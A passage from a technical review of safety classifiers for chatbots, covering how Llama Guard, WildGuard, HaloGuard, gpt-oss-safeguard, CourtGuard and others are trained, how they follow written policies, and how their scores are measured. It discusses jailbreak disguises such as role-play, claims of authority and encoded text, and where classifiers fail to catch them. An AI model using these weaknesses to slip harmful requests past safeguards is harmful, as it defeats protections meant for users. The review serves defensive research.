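OpenAI's classifier has a separate output for each of its categories, so adding a category requires new labels and more training. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues instead turned classification into an instruction that a language model could follow. Each time Llama Guard classifies something, it reads a prompt with four parts:

- An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
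- The policy, as a numbered list of categories with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each.
- The conversation.
- The format for the answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

In the tiger example, the model should answer "safe" for the user's question and "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning, for the chatbot's suggestion to steal a tiger from the zoo. The same model handles both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

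A developer can also get a score from Llama Guard's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so the developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as the first token as the score and set a threshold on it. To get a score for one category, the developer lists only that category in the prompt.

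One of Meta's internal Llama models wrote replies to Anthropic's red-team prompts, some cooperative and some refusing. The training set was small, with about 10,500 of the 13,997 labeled prompt-reply pairs. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

A model trained this way could ignore the written policy. If theft is always labeled unsafe in the training data, the model can learn to recognize theft without reading the list of categories. Inan and colleagues therefore changed the policy from one example to the next. In some examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". If the policy omits criminal planning, for example, the correct label for the advice to steal a tiger is "safe".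 They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorize them.

This teaches the model to accept harmful text when the policy doesn't forbid it. Customers can't write their own rules unless the classifier does this, but a customer who leaves out a category by mistake may lose the protection that category gave.

### Learning harm and refusal together

A harm label doesn't show whether a chatbot refused. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A correct answer and a misguided refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot refuses too often needs a separate label for refusals. They also found that open guard models handled direct requests fairly well but often failed on jailbreak prompts.

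WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that takes a prompt and a reply and predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Its training data, the larger part of WildGuardMix, consists of 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with replies.

The team had GPT-4 write two kinds of harmless prompts to accompany the harmful ones. Some only sound dangerous, like the question about Python. Others discuss a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason. Without such examples, a classifier could do well in training by flagging words such as "kill" or "bomb".

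Jailbreak prompts offer a similar shortcut, because a classifier might treat any elaborate role-play as an attack. The team collected jailbreak tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and rewrote each prompt, harmful or harmless, using two to seven of them. The presence of these tactics therefore does not determine the label.

To generate replies, the team told several language models either to comply with a prompt or to refuse it. GPT-4 wrote more replies of the kinds that an early version of the classifier had mislabeled, mostly answers that comply but include warnings.

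The researchers retrained WildGuard without each source of prompts, one at a time, to measure what that source contributed. The table gives F1 scores. The public averages cover five benchmarks for prompts and four for replies, and the other two columns come from WildGuardTest.

| Removed from training | Share of items | Harmful prompts, public average | Harmful prompts, jailbreak style | Harmful replies, public average | Refusals |
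|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 86.1 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 47% | 84.6 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.6 |
| Synthetic direct prompts | 36% | 83.6 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Prompts from live traffic | 2% | 83.9 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 88.6 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 11% | 84.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 88.4 |
| Nothing, but a separate model for each task | – | 86.0 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 87.3 |

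The 1,888 prompts from live traffic had a disproportionately large effect. Removing them cut F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the public average for prompts. They were evidently useful as examples of how people write to chatbots, even though their labels came from OpenAI's endpoint, which misses many violations.

Training one model on all three tasks mainly improved detection of harmful replies, where separate models scored six points lower on the public benchmarks. Removing the annotators' prompts from the training data caused the same drop, although those prompts have no replies attached. A likely explanation is that a model trained on both prompts and replies can apply what it learns about harmful prompts to replies, while a model trained only on replies never sees the standalone prompts.

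The evidence is mixed for Rao and colleagues' conclusion that every source is essential. WildGuard's F1 for recognizing harmful replies on WildGuardTest rose from 75.4 to 76.5 when the team left the live-traffic prompts out of its training data. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless look-alikes, because the team removed them together with the harmful prompts they were meant to balance.

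### Generating training data from a written policy

All of these developers collected or generated examples and then labeled them. In 2025, Anthropic reversed the order for its Constitutional Classifiers. It first wrote a "constitution" describing in ordinary language what is restricted and what is permitted, then used it to generate the training examples. Anthropic aimed to make the classifiers more robust against jailbreaks. It didn't release the models, and *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the first open version of the approach, for prompts only.

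HaloGuard's policy has 46 parts, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless topics. The team divided these parts into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and generated examples for each subcategory. A language model asked for "prompts about fraud" tends to return a few typical scams. Asking separately for each narrow kind of fraud covers more of the topic and shows where examples are missing.

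Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. Take this invented pair:

- "How do I get the security tag off a jacket so that the shop's alarm stays silent?"
- "How does a security tag set off a shop's alarm, and how do stores detect that someone has removed one?"

A classifier can't separate these examples by looking for "security tag" or "alarm". OpenAI's templates use the same idea, but here the harmless examples are questions people might really ask. The team wrote them from nine angles, including law, history, journalism and crime detection, and grounded them in real statutes, cases and events. When these references were checked, about 3 percent were wrong, and the team corrected them.

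The choice of angles could teach a classifier a new shortcut. If harmless prompts usually sound scholarly and harmful ones don't, the classifier may label a prompt harmless just because its writer claims to be a historian. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by rejecting supposedly harmless examples that only moved a harmful request into the past or a story, and by applying the same disguises, such as role-play, claims of authority and encoded text, to both harmful and harmless prompts.

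Harmless prompts close to a violation make up 48 percent of the final dataset, harmful prompts 35 percent and ordinary prompts 17 percent. The ordinary prompts address a different kind of false alarm. A classifier trained only on sensitive topics might flag everyday requests because they are unusually long or strangely formatted.

The developers kept each pair and all its rewritten and translated versions together, in either the training data or the test data. If a harmful prompt were in one and its counterpart in the other, memorizing the topic could raise or lower the classifier's test score.

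HaloGuard was trained mostly on synthetic data, although OpenAI had found in 2022 that large amounts of unchecked synthetic data did harm. Generators have improved greatly since GPT-3, and HaloGuard's team checked its data rather than assuming that each prompt fit its intended label. A language model compared each example with the policy and rewrote those that had drifted from it, while other filters removed refusals and empty text. But if the model that writes the examples and the model that checks them misread the policy in the same way, the error will pass into the training data.

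HaloGuard has higher average F1 scores than the open guard models its developers tested it against. The comparison doesn't show how much the paired examples contributed, because the models also differ in base model and training set size. The developers also used prompts from the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and both Aegis datasets as style examples, then tested HaloGuard on the test portions of the same datasets.

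### The loss and the thresholds

HaloGuard writes its verdict as a short label that combines "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. There are 75 possible labels. For a prompt x and a correct label made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the next correct token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the correct label is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore cause the largest adjustments. If the label itself is wrong and the model correctly gives it a low probability, training adjusts the model strongly in the wrong direction.

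After training, the developers set a separate threshold for each of the 75 labels, using data the model had not trained on. They can choose a low threshold to catch more violations on topics such as chemical weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic, and a higher one to avoid needless refusals on topics with many legitimate uses. A score of 0.4 might then be enough to block a prompt under one label but not under another.

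Setting a separate threshold for each label requires enough examples of that label. If the team used its evaluation set of 21,710 prompts to set them, it had about 290 examples per label on average, and fewer for rare categories. A threshold based on a few dozen examples can easily be too high or too low.

Training takes modest computing power. On two H100 GPUs, the version with 0.8 billion parameters took 8 hours and the version with 4 billion took 31 hours. Those times don't include generating and checking 1.26 million prompts.

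### How small can a classifier be?

Most guard models are decoders with billions of parameters, but a model doesn't need to write text to choose between labels. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) returned to an encoder in *GLiGuard*, with only 0.3 billion parameters.

GLiGuard takes the task names, the possible labels and the text to classify as one sequence, with a marker in front of each label. Its encoder relates every part of the sequence to every other part, so the output at a marker depends on both the label and the text. A small network turns that output into a score for the label. GLiGuard can therefore check for harm, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass.

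The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for each task. When only one label can be correct, such as "safe" or "unsafe", the model assigns the labels probabilities that add up to 1. When several labels can apply, as with harm categories, the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each.

Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's data, with extra category labels from GPT-4.1, so WildGuard is a useful comparison. Across five sets of prompts, GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7 and WildGuard 88.0. Across four sets of replies, GLiGuard had 82.7 and WildGuard 82.4. GLiGuard's average for prompts is slightly inflated because the team tried four ways of combining its predictions and kept the one that did best on these same benchmarks. Using the harm prediction alone would have lowered the average by only 0.7 points.

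The models differ more than their averages suggest on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On replies to these prompts, GLiGuard had an F1 of 74.3 and WildGuard 94.7. Both models learned from the same harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, but GLiGuard, the smaller model, apparently learned less from them. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still want to fix.

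On an A100 GPU, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to classify a text of 64 tokens. Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters and 421 with 4 billion, so halving its size barely reduced the time. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds because it outputs a single "yes" or "no". Much of the delay evidently comes from the number of tokens a guard model generates.

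Small encoders can also tolerate random mistakes in their training labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters and found that randomly corrupting 30 percent of the labels lowered F1 only from 83.0 to 80.6. Random errors partly cancel out, but consistent misreadings of a rule would probably do more damage.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

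Since 2025, some developers have trained guard models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, one of the best known, was trained on 127,465 examples, each with a label and a written explanation. Its supporters expected the reasoning to help with ambiguous requests, much as it helps language models solve mathematics problems.

*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) examined how much data this kind of training needs, using explanations written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Performance improved quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, but little beyond 5,000.

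To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained two versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, one to write an explanation before its verdict and one to write only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, a negligible difference. With T5, an older and smaller language model, reasoning lowered F1 by seven points, though Na suspects this is partly because T5 has difficulty building on its own text. The 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, which generates no text, reached 82.90.

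Na argues that the model settles on a verdict before it reasons. When GuardReasoner generated its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original for only about 5 percent of inputs. Confidence measured from the model's internal state was also nearly the same early in the reasoning as at the end. But a verdict that stays the same across several explanations could still depend on having an explanation, so the comparison between the two Llama versions is stronger evidence. That comparison covers only a small model, and larger ones may reason better.

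*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models at Apple and found that reasoning did improve accuracy. Its result may differ from Na's partly because the Apple team appears to have trained a model to reason and then switched the reasoning off, which puts the model at a disadvantage because it can't work the way it was trained to. Na trained a separate model to classify without reasoning.

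In the same study, however, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter safety classifier wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of acceptable texts when it reasoned and used its usual threshold, a rate few services could accept. With the threshold set to keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent, it caught 13.8 percent of violations with reasoning and 40.0 percent without.

Reasoning pushes a classifier's scores toward 0 or 1, even when its verdict is wrong. Suppose a service allows 10 false alarms per 1,000 acceptable messages, but the classifier gives 30 of those messages a score of 0.99. The threshold must then be above 0.99, so the classifier misses every violation that scores 0.99 or lower. Without reasoning, the classifier's mistakes tended to have scores nearer the middle, which a threshold can separate from clear violations.

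In one case, a model raised its estimate of the probability that a safe message was unsafe from 9 to 99 percent as it reasoned. Chegini and colleagues found a similar rise on average across false positives. Part of that rise is inevitable because they selected messages that the model ended up flagging, but the loss of recall doesn't depend on that selection. Na found a similar gap at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, where recall was 44.8 percent for the encoder and 10.1 percent for GuardReasoner. However, the two models differ in more than reasoning.

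Instructions can recover some of the recall that models lose when they reason. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, to flag a text only if it was at least 90 percent certain, its recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5 to 40.1 percent at the same false-positive rate. Across their tests, models still generally did better without reasoning at this false-positive rate.

Written reasoning is also slow. Na estimates that the encoder needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning model, but this assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every token it writes. In practice, language models store their earlier calculations, so the difference would be much smaller. The reasoning model would still be slower, because it has to write its tokens one after another.

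In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without having the model write it out. They started with ARBITER, a guard model that writes the best case for a prompt being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. They then trained a new model, LR-GUARD, to represent these three steps in 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. LR-GUARD took 0.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER, and can reconstruct the written reasoning on request.

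The table compares F1 scores for classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset. The first column of scores is for the best classifier without reasoning in Islam and colleagues' comparison.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Written reasoning (ARBITER) | Compressed reasoning (LR-GUARD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| ToxicChat | 82.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |

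Written reasoning made almost no difference on data from the same source as the training data, but it may help more on data from another source. After training on Aegis 2.0, ARBITER had an F1 of 84.2 on WildGuardMix, while the best classifier without reasoning had 82.1. These classifiers have different base models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

A company may still want written reasons so that its staff can review a decision or explain it to a user. LR-GUARD takes 2.8 seconds per prompt to reconstruct them, but a service could request them only for messages it has flagged. The reconstructed reasons never affect the verdict, however, and LR-GUARD learned to write them by imitating ARBITER's explanations. It can therefore give a plausible reason for a decision it made on other grounds.

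## Can a classifier follow a policy it was not trained on?

Most moderation classifiers learn one set of rules from their training labels, but services have different rules and change them. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never prescribe treatment. A classifier that had learned to flag all medical advice would block the permitted explanations, and the startup would have to label new examples and retrain it.

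The startup can't simply edit the classifier's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is trained only on labeled texts, without the policy itself, and infers the rules from what the flagged texts have in common.

Some developers therefore give the classifier the written policy with each message, which can add a lot of text. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's.

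### Llama Guard's early test

Llama Guard has taken a policy as part of its prompt since 2023, and its developers varied that policy during training. Inan and colleagues tested whether it could adapt to someone else's rules by running it on OpenAI's evaluation set. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own endpoint scored 0.856.

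Llama Guard beat the endpoint on OpenAI's data, but this is weak evidence that it followed OpenAI's policy. It had already scored 0.837 under the wrong policy, so most of its success came from the overlap between the two sets of rules. Swapping the categories added only 0.010. Scores were lower when Llama Guard also had to find the right category, partly because its taxonomy doesn't separate hate, calls for violence against a group, and other violence.

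Inan and colleagues also retrained Llama Guard on ToxicChat. With 20 percent of the training data, about 1,000 messages, it did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of the data. Earlier moderation training evidently reduces the number of labeled examples a model needs to learn a new policy, but the company still has to label some under that policy.

In a later test, Majumdar and colleagues gave a newer Llama Guard 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Only 27 of the posts were violations, so the exact scores are uncertain, and Llama Guard's developers built it for chatbots rather than social media. Even so, moderation training seems to have made the model harder to steer with a new policy.

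### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two open models that read a policy each time they classify a text. A developer supplies the policy and the text, and the model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. OpenAI first developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained that model on policy-labeling tasks, rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

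OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels under every policy. The paper also reports F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | Correct under all policies | OpenAI's evaluation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
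|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without safeguard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without safeguard training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column look low because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3 percent would mean about 86 percent accuracy on each policy. Safeguard training raised the first-column score by 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one.

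On the public datasets the gains were only 2.5 to 4.2 points. These datasets are also a poor test of unfamiliar rules, because OpenAI used its own policies for its own evaluation set and adapted a short prompt from them for ToxicChat. The T5 classifier that LMSYS trained on ToxicChat in 2024 had an F1 of 82.2 on that dataset, higher than any model in the table. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

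### Roblox Guard

Nandwana and colleagues tried to make a classifier flexible by training it on many policies. They built Roblox Guard 1.0 (2025) by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 384,233 examples. Just over half of the examples came from Aegis, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, and the team kept each dataset's own taxonomy instead of converting them all to one. They also varied the order of the model's reasoning, verdict and category so that the model would not depend on a fixed format.

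The other examples were synthetic. One language model used Roblox's policy to write prompts meant to provoke violations, three others answered them, and additional models labeled the results.

On Roblox's own test set, Roblox Guard had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o, 15.1 for WildGuard and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. About 31 percent of the exchanges in this set violate Roblox's policy, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 47. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored far below that, so they evidently missed most of the violations.

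This result apparently depends mainly on training examples written to fit Roblox's rules, although Nandwana and colleagues present it as a success for a model that adapts without special tuning. When they removed these synthetic examples from training, F1 on the Roblox test fell from 79.6 to 20.3, even though the model still received Roblox's categories in its prompt. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

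Datasets with taxonomies that Roblox Guard wasn't trained on are a fairer test. Of the seven models compared, it had the highest F1 on ToxicChat (79.1) but the lowest on OpenAI's evaluation set (70.3).

### CourtGuard

CourtGuard, from February 2026, needs no moderation training. It splits policy documents into short overlapping passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the reply being judged. Two copies of a language model then debate the reply. The "attacker" argues that it breaks the policy or could cause harm, and the "defender" argues that it complies, falls under an exemption or would be of little practical use. After two rounds, a "judge" scores the reply from 1 to 3 on each of regulatory threat and practical threat. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe.

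The second score can override the policy. A reply that clearly breaks a rule but poses little practical danger gets 3 + 1 = 4, which counts only as borderline. This may suit a general safety filter, but a company that bans profanity or advertising wants the ban enforced even when nobody could be hurt.

To test whether CourtGuard could adapt to a new policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90 percent correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b got 86 percent. With so few edits, CourtGuard's true accuracy could be from about 83 to 94 percent, and its lead of four edits over gpt-oss-20b could easily be chance. A language model could also recognize vandalism without reading Wikipedia's rules, because the idea is familiar.

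In a second test, CourtGuard judged 33 cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with it on 31 of them (93.9 percent). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning instead of deciding the cases independently, which tends to raise agreement.

With gpt-oss-20b as the underlying model, CourtGuard's accuracy on 300 replies from a jailbreak dataset rose from 84.0 percent when it could search one safety policy to 88.7 percent when it could also search OpenAI's. CourtGuard can't apply a rule that is missing from its documents or that its search fails to retrieve.

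### Changing one clause

A classifier can score well under a new policy either by following the policy or by applying a general notion of harm. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing one clause of the policy and keeping the message the same. Suppose one of a policy's ten rules forbids help with theft, and a user asks how to remove a security tag from a jacket without setting off the shop's alarm. The right verdict is "unsafe". If the researchers delete that rule and keep the other nine, the right verdict becomes "safe", however objectionable the request, and a classifier that still flags the message is not following the policy.

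Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test in *LPG* on texts that broke a rule. After they deleted only the violated rules, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent with written reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom rules, did so only 36 percent of the time.

When the team deleted the whole policy, all three models flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard therefore needs some list of rules to flag a text, but it often gives the same verdict when the relevant rule is missing from the list. Some of these verdicts may be correct, since a text could break a second rule that the dataset doesn't record. Qwen3-4B's 64 percent may overstate how well it follows the policy. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9, so some of its "safe" verdicts could reflect a general tendency to flag too little.

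The team also shuffled the rules, which should not affect accuracy when the rules are independent. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6 to 72.8 percent. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77 percent.

Researchers can run the same kind of test by swapping entire policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images. For example, one policy permits a nude image in context, while a stricter family policy blocks it.

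Some developers want a classifier to flag certain harmful text even when its policy omits the relevant category. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed categories from the policy during training, much as Llama Guard's developers did, but rewarded their model for flagging text in those categories anyway and suggesting a name for the missing category. This could catch a new danger that the policy's writers overlooked. It would also cause false alarms for a company that left the category out on purpose.

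### Changing only the wording

A classifier that follows a policy should also give the same verdict when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with language models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely. Their task differs from chat moderation, but they also read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe".

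The team rewrote the policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the team measured how often that happened and subtracted that rate from the rate of changed verdicts. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

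| Judge | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes, all same-meaning rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

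Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the four smaller judges react about equally strongly to meaningful and meaningless changes. The lenient policy changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, while no type of rewrite changed more than about 10 percent beyond the usual variation. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. But a judge could produce this result by becoming more lenient about everything, so the test doesn't show that the judges changed the right verdicts.

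Even with the smaller effect, a company that moves its exceptions to the top of the document for readability could unintentionally change several verdicts in every hundred. Irrelevant additions such as version numbers and review notes also changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, showed no extra changes from the rewrites, so stronger models may largely avoid the problem. But it still changed 6.3 percent of its verdicts when the team ran the same prompt again.

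### Exceptions and invented rules

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions, so a classifier often has to combine several rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behavior into a violation. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts and terms, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

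The models had to list every rule the conversation violated, usually five to seven. The table shows how often they got the whole list right. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time and was given the related exceptions and conditions.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
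| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Getting the whole list right is a demanding standard. On the independent rules, GPT-5.5's lists and the correct lists disagreed on only about 10 percent of the rules that appeared in either. Language models decided the gold labels by majority vote and experts checked only a sample, so errors in the labels also limit the scores. If 1 percent of the rule labels were wrong, about 28 percent of the hardest policies, which have 33 rules each, would contain at least one wrong label.

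Label errors can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's score dropped from 38.6 to 2.0 percent when the policy gained exceptions and conditions. Judging one rule at a time raised the score to 42.3 percent, so the model can apply most rules once someone has worked out which ones belong together. Judging rules separately is hard for live traffic, because a service would need to run about 29 checks per conversation.

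When the rules were independent, a common error was to match a keyword and ignore who was speaking or whether the chatbot had endorsed the statement. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and missed other details that ruled it out.

### The price of flexibility

A company whose rules rarely change may do better to train a classifier on them. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on their company's 14-category policy and compared it with models that read the same policy in the prompt. The test covered 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot replies. Shieldstral, in the table, is a guard model that reads the policy in its prompt, released by Mistral in 2026.

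| Model | Where it gets the policy | F1, requests | F1, replies | Tokens written per item | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training | 88.8 | 89.0 | 0 | 1.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Prompt | 76.5 | 67.9 | 1,758 | 3.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Prompt | 74.7 | 64.7 | 875 | 3.2× |
| Shieldstral 3B | Prompt | 73.5 | 71.0 | 1 | 2.0× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Prompt | 88.5 | 80.3 | 627 | 5.3× |

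Iris had an advantage because its developers also wrote the policy and built the test. But DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, nearly matched it on requests without any training on this policy. Either DeepSeek relied mostly on the written rules, or the criteria for harm it had already learned happen to resemble them. The models specialized for reading policies were given the same text and did much worse.

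Most of the extra time goes into writing out the reasoning. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, replacing short category descriptions with Bluesky's full policy, which is about 2,800 words longer, slowed the open model Gemma 4 only modestly, from 61 posts a minute to 49. Roblox Guard, which writes only about 20 tokens, took 0.87 seconds per item. CourtGuard needs at least five rounds of writing to reach a verdict, two from each debater and one from the judge.

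To save time and computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, which sometimes runs while the user is already reading the reply. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16 percent of total computing power. Li and colleagues instead built a guard model, LPG, that compresses the reasoning into 10 internal tokens and then lists the violated rules. It ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

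### Rules that people read differently

A model can't reliably follow a policy that doesn't settle the case. Majumdar and colleagues had two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, cite the Bluesky rules behind their verdicts. The models cited much the same rules when their verdicts matched, but often cited different parts of the policy when their verdicts differed. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it, and two human moderators could disagree in the same way.

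More specific rules make the models more accurate. Given only category names and short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed instructions on what each category covers and excludes roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent.

If people can't agree on how to apply a rule, they can't produce reliable gold labels for testing whether a model applies it correctly. A company with a catch-all rule, like the "common sense" clause in WildGuardTest's instructions, should probably rewrite it before choosing a classifier. Policy-reading models make this easier, because the company can edit the rule and rerun its test cases without retraining the model.

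Language models can also draft the missing detail. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short human description, searches the web and writes a full moderation policy. On OpenAI's evaluation set, two small language models did better with these policies than with category definitions alone or with labeled examples. The added rules decide cases that the short description left open, so the company still has to check whether it agrees with those decisions.

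## How is performance measured, and what do current scores show?

Papers can report very different scores for the same classifier on the same dataset. OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat, while Suleymanov and colleagues report 32. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. It also depends on how common violations are in the test data, whether the classifier judges the message or the reply, and how researchers handle categories the classifier doesn't have.

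### The area under the precision-recall curve

Researchers can plot precision against recall at every threshold, rather than choosing one, and measure the area under the curve (AUPRC). This area measures how well the classifier ranks violations above acceptable messages.

The table ranks eight invented messages by score. Each row shows the precision and recall the classifier would have if the threshold were set just below that row's score.

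| Score | Gold label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Violation | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | Acceptable | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | Violation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | Acceptable | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | Acceptable | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | Violation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | Acceptable | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | Acceptable | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each violation: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72. If the three violations had the three highest scores, the result would be 1.

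Random scores get an AUPRC close to the share of violations in a dataset, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. In 2023 tests by Inan and colleagues, Perspective API had an AUPRC of 0.728 on Llama Guard's own test prompts and 0.532 on ToxicChat. Random scores would get about 0.48 on Llama Guard's prompts, nearly half of which are violations, and at most 0.13 on ToxicChat. Perspective API was therefore further above chance on ToxicChat, even though its AUPRC was lower there.

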